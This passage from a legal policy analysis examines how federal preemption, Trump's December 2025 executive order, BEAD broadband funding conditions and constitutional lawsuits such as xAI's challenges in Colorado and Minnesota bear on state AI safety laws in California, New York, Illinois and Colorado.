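An obstruction argument would start from Trump's stated policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which state reporting duties arguably undermine. But that policy comes from an executive order and is not in any statute. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers." The case concerned immigrants Kansas had prosecuted for using other people's Social Security numbers, but the reasoning applies equally to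 a preference for light AI regulation.

Existing federal law therefore does not seem to preempt SB 53 as a whole, though it could do so in a particular case. Besides arguing preemption, opponents can challenge a state law under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, its guarantee of equal protection or its protection of free speech.

California also wrote an exception into SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A president can tell agencies what to put in their contracts. A secrecy clause for a model built for the military would probably prevail over the duty to publish. A clause forbidding a contractor to publish any safety framework, even for its consumer products, would look more like regulation than purchasing. Courts struck down President Clinton's ban on contractors that replaced strikers for that reason.

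### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally broader than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the frameworks and model reports the act requires are now identical to California's. Illinois copied this model, and Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

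| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
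| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bars local rules on the subject | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois law and the White House accord differ most on audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires a company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The accord lets companies keep their audits private, so from 2028 outsiders may learn more through the Illinois law than through the accord.

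The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers ownership and contact details. This registration rule resembles a license, but the bill does not let officials reject a developer because they think its model is unsafe. Registration is open, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

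California and Illinois bar their own cities from regulating frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states evidently see some value in a single set of rules, at least within their borders.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add to it. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A federal ceiling, like the medical device law in *Riegel*, stops states from going further.

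Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If that requirement were a floor, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines, and developers operating in either state would still have to meet them. If it were a ceiling, federal law would override the 72-hour deadlines. Whether Illinois could still require audits would depend on how Congress described the subject of the ceiling. A ceiling on "incident reporting" would leave the audit requirement in place, but one on "frontier model safety" would probably override it.

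California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) asked congressional leaders for a floor. He argued that states can respond quickly to new technology and that Congress has often copied what they tried first. The argument against a floor is that a company can pay different wages in different states, but it usually trains and releases one model for the whole country. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Under a floor, the strictest large state could then set policy for residents of other states, who did not elect its legislators.

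That objection is weaker while state laws are similar and mostly require disclosure. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The objection would be stronger if one state began to ban models or dictate how developers train them.

California and New York can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict, even if it is only a guidance document. Illinois can do the same for its whole law, but only if the federal standard requires outside audits. Federal officials could therefore simplify compliance without preempting state law if they wrote standards that strict.

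A pure moratorium would set a ceiling with no federal standard beneath it. A House draft from June instead combines federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Congress has to be careful how it structures such a bar, because it can regulate people and companies but cannot give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law for that reason in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the law forbade states to authorize sports betting. A moratorium would be legally safest if it gave developers a federal right to build models free of certain state rules.

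## The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Congress declined twice in 2025 to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. On December 11, Trump tried to get some of the same results through Executive Order 14365. Because an executive order could not void the laws, he told officials to sue states, withhold grants from them, look for powers that two existing agencies could use to preempt the laws, and draft a bill.

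The order opens with three complaints about state laws: fifty different sets of rules are hard on companies, especially start-ups; some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models; and some states regulate what happens outside their borders. Trump's example of the second was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disfavor people because of their race, sex or another protected trait. He argued that the ban might force models to give false results.

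### Sacks and the Republican governors

The order gave David Sacks, then the AI and crypto czar, a role in every step except the instructions on broadband money. Trump told officials to consult him on the lawsuits, the evaluation of state laws, the review of grants and the work of both agencies, and made him joint author of the draft bill. A photograph in Pluribus News (2026) shows Sacks beside Trump at the signing, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the failed moratorium. Sacks said that day that the administration would target the most onerous state rules and leave child safety laws alone.

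Some objections came from Trump's own party. A few days before the signing, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida correctly wrote that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, though Congress could. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected to the goal as well as the method. In June 2025 she had led a letter from 17 Republican governors against the moratorium, and that November she urged Washington to drop preemption so that states could keep protecting children. The order's exemption for child safety addresses part of her complaint, but not DeSantis's objection to preemption by executive order.

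### Seven tasks and what came of them

Trump assigned seven tasks, four with fixed dates. One concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it.

| Task | Official in charge | Deadline | Legal authority cited | Latest reported status |
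|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | Attorney general | Jan 10, 2026 | No statute | Created Jan 9 |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | Mar 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on NTIA's functions | Unpublished in June |
| Notice denying listed states leftover BEAD money | Commerce secretary, through the head of NTIA | Mar 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), on BEAD applications and uses | Not issued by early September |
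| Review of other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | No statute | Trump required no public report |
| Proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | FCC chairman | 90 days after the list appears | No statute | Deadline not yet running in June |
| Policy statement on "truthful outputs" | FTC chairman | Mar 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45, on deceptive practices | Proposed Jul 1; comments closed Jul 31 |
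| Draft federal law | Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser | None | None needed | Four-page framework in March |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The department had the easiest job, because it can already sue states and needed only a memo to assign lawyers. When S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) asked about the task force, the department referred it to that memo and declined to say more.

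Trump's order lets the task force challenge a state law for burdening interstate commerce, for conflicting with federal regulations, or on any other ground the attorney general considers sound. The Institute for Law & AI reads this as permission to use whatever legal theory the Justice Department can come up with. A judge would still have to find that the law violates the Constitution or a federal law before striking it down, and inconsistency with Trump's policy wouldn't be enough.

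The three tasks due on March 11 were all late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of quickly writing novel policies that would hold up in court. The missing Commerce list caused the most trouble because other tasks depended on it. Without it, NTIA could not tell which states to exclude from the funding, and the FCC's 90-day period could not begin. The task force could sue without the list but lost a source of referrals.

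In February two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Lutnick to include their own states' AI laws on the list. But Commerce may have had political as well as legal reasons to hesitate, because Texas also has a broad AI law. Including it would have annoyed allies, and leaving it out would have made the list easy to attack as partisan.

Publishing the list would not have voided any state laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's note to clients, explained that voiding a law would require a lawsuit and an injunction, which could take years, and advised companies to keep complying with state laws in the meantime.

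#### The FTC's theory

The FTC released its draft policy statement 112 days late. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI work had mostly dealt with companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The proposal instead concerns what the models produce. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The argument is that a state law conflicts with this ban if it makes a developer replace an accurate output with an inaccurate one, because the developer would have to deceive its users to obey. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) called Colorado's law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

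The theory works for a state law that orders a chatbot to misstate a fact, but it fits Colorado's law badly. That law mainly covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and it required reasonable care to avoid discrimination. A credit score is a prediction, and a bank that changes its formula to treat applicants more evenly has not obviously lied to anyone.

The example was also out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the original law by the time the proposal came out, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The comment period ended on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final statement.

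#### The subjects left to the states

Trump told Sacks and Kratsios that their draft law should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on three subjects: child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), and a state's own purchase and use of AI. He allowed for other subjects to be added later. Sacks and Kratsios sent Congress the resulting framework in March.

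These exemptions cover only the draft law. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one. Legislators who took the exemptions as a promise were relying on Sacks's remarks and on officials' likely reluctance to be seen fighting a law that protects children from chatbots.

### The money

Trump targeted the BEAD money that states had not spent on building networks. In 2025 NTIA changed the program to favor the cheapest technology over fiber, and about $21 billion of the $42 billion was left after the states' first round of plans. States hoped to use it for things like digital literacy, devices or better emergency call systems. Under the order, a state with a listed AI law would get none of these "non-deployment" funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

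NTIA repeatedly delayed the notice. On March 6 the agency postponed it to study the comments it had received and to hear from state broadband officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that at a House hearing on June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance on the money "this summer" but said there was "no final decision" on the AI condition. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI."

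On September 3, NTIA announced that states could apply for some of the leftover money to connect homes and businesses that the first round had missed. It deferred all other uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day, it said that guidance would not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

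This delay weakened the threat. NTIA was holding back money from every state, including those that didn't regulate AI, so a state gained nothing by dropping an AI law. The delay also irritated Republicans. Senators Deb Fischer, Jerry Moran and Susan Collins had written in March to press for another round of network building.

The order goes further with other discretionary grants. Trump asked every agency whether it could limit them to states that have no conflicting AI laws or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while the grant lasts. A state that signed could keep its law on the books, but companies could ignore it during that period.

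### The law on funding conditions

The federal government often attaches conditions to grants, and states can turn the money down. The Supreme Court set the main limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5% of highway grants from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, and it sued and lost. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that spending has to serve the general welfare, on which courts defer heavily to Congress, and that a condition has to meet four further requirements:

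- **Clear notice.** Congress has to state the condition unambiguously, so that states know what they are agreeing to.
- **Relation to the program.** The condition has to bear on the federal interest in the program. Drinking ages did, because highways are supposed to be safe and teenagers were driving across state lines to drink.
- **No independent bar.** The government cannot pay a state to violate the Constitution.
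- **No coercion.** The pressure cannot be so great that it becomes compulsion.

The Court first struck down a condition as coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid funding. Seven justices found this threat unconstitutional, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head." After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their existing funding.

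An AI condition on BEAD funding would probably fail the requirement that states have clear notice of funding conditions. The 2021 statute does not mention state AI laws, and states had submitted their plans before Trump signed the order. The administration could argue that it has not yet awarded the leftover money, so a state would learn of the condition before accepting any. But *Dole* requires Congress itself to make the condition clear, so a notice from NTIA would not be enough.

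NTIA's best support in the text is a clause that lets it approve any use of the money it finds necessary for the program's goals. It would take a generous reading for that clause to also let NTIA disqualify a state over an unrelated law.

On the second requirement, Trump told Commerce to explain in the notice how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that run on fast networks. Roth spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI. Courts have been lenient about this requirement, so the argument might survive, but it is still a stretch. It is hard to see how the safety frameworks and incident reports that California's SB 53 requires raise the cost of building rural broadband.

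A more basic objection is that the president would be adding this condition on his own, whereas Congress wrote the conditions in *Dole* and *NFIB*. In 2018, a federal appeals court struck down an immigration condition he had added the same way. Congress had also considered a proposal unusually close to what Trump then ordered. The moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1, would have worked through broadband grants.

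### California's share

California has the best-known frontier model law and would be an obvious candidate for the list. Commerce allocated it about $1.86 billion from BEAD in 2023. On August 31, 2026, the administration formally offered $1.42 billion of that to connect 270,000 homes and businesses, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. The AI condition does not apply to the $1.42 billion because it is deployment money. The amount at risk is the remainder:

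$1.86 billion − $1.42 billion = $0.44 billion

The remainder is about 0.14% of California's 2025–26 budget of about $321 billion, and the state would receive it only once.

| | Money threatened | Share of a state's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dole* | 5% of highway grants | Under 0.5% | Upheld |
| *NFIB* | All Medicaid grants | Over 10% | Struck down |
| California and the AI condition | About $440 million, once | About 0.14% | No ruling |

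California would therefore have a poor argument that the condition is coercive, and would do better to rely on lack of notice and the president's lack of authority. The same figures also make the threat weak. Losing $440 million would hurt the programs that need it, but California can afford the loss if it considers SB 53 important. The state also has less to lose than its size suggests, with about 4% of all BEAD money but only 2% of what is left.

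A separate dispute gives some idea of how California responds when a condition is actually attached to federal money. NTIA attached "Condition 50" to the deployment grants. Dayen reports that California had to agree not to enforce its broadband laws for 14 years against internet providers that receive the money, including its laws on net neutrality and mandatory low-income plans. Consumer advocates urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported in November that California took the $1.4 billion anyway but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules.

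Condition 50 is easier to defend than an AI condition because it at least concerns broadband. If California was willing to take money on those terms and dispute them later, it might well do the same with an AI condition.

### What the states did

States kept passing AI laws after the order, though fewer states did so, according to counts in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Babwah Brennen directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University.

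| | By July 1, 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States that enacted them | 39 | 29 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

The number of AI laws fell by 10% and the number of states passing them fell by 26%, so the average per state that passed any rose from 3.1 to 3.8. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1. In 2025, states passed another 38 AI laws in the second half of the year.

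The subjects of state AI laws changed more than the total number. In 2025, only California and New York regulated companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In the first half of 2026, 14 states did, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and set rules on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors. States also enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI.

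Broad rules on algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much narrower one. New York scaled back its RAISE Act on frontier models, and Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections from California's frontier-model law, leaving out risk assessments and incident reports. Illinois was stricter and required audits.

In February, the White House told the leaders of Utah's state senate that it was firmly against a Republican legislator's bill on AI transparency. The bill did not become law. Axios described a wider pattern of White House calls to legislators in Republican states and called the approach "whack-a-mole."

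### How much of this the order caused

Most AI bills fail in any year. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, cites a count by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, that 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills (12%) became law in 2025. Only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. (MultiState and Babwah Brennen define AI laws differently, so their totals for 2025 don't match.) The institute used the figures to argue that the administration exaggerates the patchwork of state laws. At that rate, about seven of every eight bills would have died without any order, so a list of bills that died in 2026 is very weak evidence that the order had an effect.

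The drop from 39 states to 29 appears to be stronger evidence of the order's effect, but legislative schedules account for some of it. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten missing states.

The numbers offer little evidence that Republican legislators deferred to Trump. If they had, the remaining drop should be mostly in Republican states, but by July 1, 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law in 2026, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

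Fear of losing broadband money should also show up as a difference between states with large and small allocations. At first sight it does, since states with new AI laws had an average BEAD allocation of $742 million and the others $921 million. But two very large states produce the gap. California was still in session and widely expected to pass AI laws later in the year. Texas, with $3.3 billion, was not meeting. With California moved to the first group and Texas left out, the averages are about $780 million for states with new laws and $745 million for the rest. (Babwah Brennen does the California step too, but seems to have printed the two resulting averages the wrong way round.)

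The retreat from broad discrimination laws began before the order. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025) found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills introduced that year had failed. Colorado had postponed its law in August 2025, four months before Trump attacked it, and the law also faced a lawsuit. New York trimmed the RAISE Act after the order, but the state was probably not giving in, because the result is still the kind of disclosure law that the administration dislikes.

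The change in the subjects of state bills is better evidence that the order had some effect. States moved toward child safety and data centers, two of the areas Trump had exempted. Babwah Brennen thinks the exemptions may have limited the order's chilling effect but adds that both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. Parents' lawsuits over chatbots and voters' anger about electricity bills had given legislators other reasons to act. Pluribus News was a little more confident of an effect, concluding that Trump's efforts "likely altered" the types of bills that passed while doing little to reduce their number.

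That seems about right, but the pressure in Utah came from direct contact with legislators, which the White House could have made without an executive order. Still, a bill's sponsor may take a complaint more seriously when the Justice Department has a task force for suing states.

Illinois is the clearest example of a state the order did not deter. Its BEAD allocation is about $1 billion. At the end of June, Illinois and California were the only states still waiting for NTIA to approve their final plans. At the June 30 hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, found it hard to believe this was a coincidence, since both states are heavily Democratic. Roth denied holding California to a different standard. Six days later, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the strictest frontier model law in the country.

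## Challenging state AI laws in court

A lawsuit is the only tool in Trump's December 2025 order that could invalidate a state AI law. Preemption is a weak argument while Congress has passed no AI statute, so challengers rely on limits that the Constitution places on states. Elon Musk's company xAI made several of these constitutional arguments when it sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado replaced the challenged law in May, and no judge had ruled on any of the claims by mid-November.

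### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about medical care, education, jobs, loans and housing. Both developers and the businesses that deployed their systems had to take reasonable care. Developers also had to publish how they managed risks and report known problems to the state attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

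The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact." The word "impact" meant a lender could be liable for a model that turned down too many applicants from one group, even if nobody intended it. But the law allowed a company to use AI to widen its pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

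Polis signed the bill with "reservations," and in 2025 he and Attorney General Phil Weiser asked legislators to postpone it until January 2027, but the legislature delayed it only to June 30, 2026. Weiser had by then called the bill "really problematic." xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes these remarks against the state.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued that the law burdened interstate commerce, violated free speech and equal protection, and was too vague to follow. The vagueness claim has some force against phrases such as "high-level summaries" of training data. It has less against "reasonable care," a standard that courts apply every day in negligence cases.

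### Burdens on interstate commerce

Courts have long held that Congress's power over interstate commerce limits the states even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against Michigan and New York because they let local wineries ship directly to customers while restricting out-of-state wineries. Colorado's AI law had the same rules for a developer in Denver as for one in Palo Alto. xAI points out that none of the major developers has its headquarters in Colorado, but that alone does not amount to discrimination. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running gas stations, even though the state had no refiners of its own.

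A court can still strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The company already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant in Arizona to comply. The Court ruled that improving the reputation of Arizona melons did not justify that expense.

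*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to win a challenge to a state law without showing that the law discriminates against out-of-state businesses. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The pork industry argued that states may not pass laws that in practice control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws have effects in other states.

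The industry also lost its *Pike* claim, 5–4, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Three of them thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four of the five thought the industry had not even alleged a substantial burden. Six of the nine justices still supported keeping the balancing test, so challengers can still bring *Pike* claims, though they are hard to win.

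Opponents of state AI laws complain that the strictest large state sets AI policy for the whole country. The pork industry made a similar argument against a California law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. After *Ross*, that argument is not enough on its own to invalidate a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause.

xAI therefore relies on an exception. In a footnote, the Court distinguished laws that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions" by people with no connection to the state. Colorado's law protected Colorado residents wherever they happened to be, so xAI argued that it could be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok to make a decision about a visiting Coloradan. This looks like a real flaw in the drafting. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on bullion dealers that covered sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world. But Colorado's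 law applied only to companies doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledges that it has customers and many registered users there. A judge could also fix the problem by barring Colorado from applying the law to decisions made elsewhere.

For the balancing test, xAI weighs the cost of retraining Grok against benefits it calls speculative, because the legislature made no findings that AI systems were discriminating. It adds that older civil rights laws already forbid discriminatory outcomes in the same fields. If so, Colorado's law added little benefit, but it also added less cost, since companies already had to avoid those outcomes.

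A Commerce Clause challenge to California's SB 53 would be weaker. A developer can publish a safety framework without retraining its models, and it can use much the same document in every state.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

xAI makes two free-speech claims. One is that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change what Grok tells people. Colorado could answer that it was regulating decisions about loans and jobs, which are conduct, whatever software a business uses to make them. xAI's other claim is that the disclosure duties make the company itself speak. This one matters more for other states because so many of their AI laws rely on disclosure.

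When a government dictates the content of someone's speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. The Supreme Court created a more lenient test in *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

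xAI argues that the lenient test covers only misleading advertisements. Its own examples count against this. The complaint cites calorie counts on menus and country-of-origin labels on meat as purely factual disclosures that courts have accepted, and neither was a correction to a misleading advertisement.

xAI is more persuasive when it argues that Colorado's disclosures were controversial. To write them, a developer had to apply the state's definition of discrimination, and researchers have proposed dozens of competing measures of fairness. xAI suggested that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. A 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California helps here. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, another Musk company challenged a state law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges found that this probably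 compelled companies to express opinions on contested political questions.

Some parts of a frontier-model law are more vulnerable to that reasoning than others. A report that a model caused a death is a statement of fact. A summary of catastrophic risks involves more judgment, so it is easier to challenge, although whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is not the same kind of political controversy. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own framework, so no developer has to adopt California's opinions.

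*xAI v. Bonta* could settle part of this. The case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. xAI sued to block the law in late 2025, according to Simpson. A judge refused to block it, and by the spring xAI had taken the case to the same appeals court, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

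### The equal-protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws." The Justice Department (2026) relied only on an equal protection claim when it announced its intervention. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal."

The argument has four premises. Colorado has not filed an answer, but its statute and earlier Supreme Court cases suggest how it could reply to each.

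1. *The law makes companies take race into account.* To avoid unequal results, a business has to measure its system's results by race and sex and adjust the system when they differ. The department wrote that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado could reply that the law covered only "unlawful" impact and required reasonable care, which is less than equal results. A lender can sometimes reduce a disparity without using race at all, by dropping a variable that does little to predict repayment. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted liability for unintended disparities in housing, though it warned against quotas.
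2. *The diversity exemption favors some groups.* xAI argues that a company could give preference to minority applicants without liability, while a company that aimed only at accuracy would face the full force of the law. Colorado could reply that the exemption covered widening the pool, for example by advertising a job in more places, and did not cover choosing among the people in it. Other civil rights laws would still apply to that choice.
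3. *Every racial classification by a state has to pass strict scrutiny, however good its purpose.* The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard. Colorado would have to accept the rule. It could deny that the rule applies, because the statute sorted nobody by race and the exemption did not order anyone to do so.
4. *The law fails strict scrutiny.* The legislature identified no specific past discrimination to remedy, and the exemption had no end point. This is where Colorado is weakest. It could say that it wanted to stop discrimination happening now, and point to lawsuits over hiring and tenant-screening software that xAI's own complaint mentions. But those suits rely on older laws, which supports xAI's point that Colorado already had other ways to reach the same goal.

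If all four premises are true, the law is at least partly unconstitutional. A judge who accepted only the argument against the exemption could strike down the exemption and keep the duty of care, so the challengers need the first premise to invalidate the whole law.

That premise would also threaten much older laws. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate could be promoted right away. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had done well, but under a civil rights statute. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would one day have to decide whether liability for unintended disparities violates equal protection. A broad federal win in Colorado would begin to settle that question for employers and landlords who have never used AI.

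### From the lawsuit to the replacement law

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the department a right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Colorado did not object, and the judge granted the request the same day.

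This right may explain why the department relied on equal protection rather than interstate commerce. The memo creating its task force had listed interstate commerce as a ground for suing states, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The department's announcement about Colorado does not mention the task force.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, Colorado and the Justice Department also asked for a pause on April 24 because legislators might soon replace or amend the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause three days later. xAI planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while a case continues. Chung's order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing anything a company does until 14 days after the ruling on that request. The protection covers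 the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same session. After the state adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to file its request.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, about when he and Weiser had wanted the old law to start. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the old law never took effect.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
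|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Those that materially influence one |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notices, documentation and explanations |
| Developers | Publish how they manage discrimination risks; report problems to the state | Give documentation to the businesses that use the system |
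| Businesses using the system | Risk-management policies and impact assessments | Notify people; make further disclosures after an adverse outcome |
| Individuals | Notice that they are dealing with AI | Can correct inaccurate personal data |

The right column follows the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

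Weiser's office proposed rules in August, revised them in October and must adopt a final version before January 1. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the schedule. Weiser had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise would not bind him later.

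Companies may have more time than the Chamber's letter suggests. As of November 16, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket listed no request for an injunction, so Chung's pause could easily outlast the new law's start date. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to file, and a ruling might take months more. As worded, Chung's order protects every company, including those that never sued. It also has no provision for what happens if xAI decides not to file.

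xAI now has less to gain from filing. A duty to notify people and explain decisions does not force a company to adjust its results by race, so the equal-protection claim has lost most of its target. The speech claim fits the new law better because disclosure is still compulsory. If xAI dropped equal protection, the Justice Department would lose its automatic right to take part, though a judge could still allow it to stay.

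### Minnesota

*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had also backed xAI against Minnesota. The state bans "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude or sexual images from ordinary photographs of people. Each violation can cost a company $500,000. xAI argued that the ban restricts too much lawful speech.

The law was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27, nearly three months after the governor had signed it, and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank denied that request on July 31 because xAI's delay in suing suggested that the harm was not urgent. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction for similar reasons. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claims, and the company appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's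 *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The ruling was also a defeat for the Justice Department, as Klasfeld (2026) noted in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. But it has little value as a precedent on AI, because a company that sued promptly could make the same argument and get a different result. Frank did signal some sympathy for the state. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored Minnesota.

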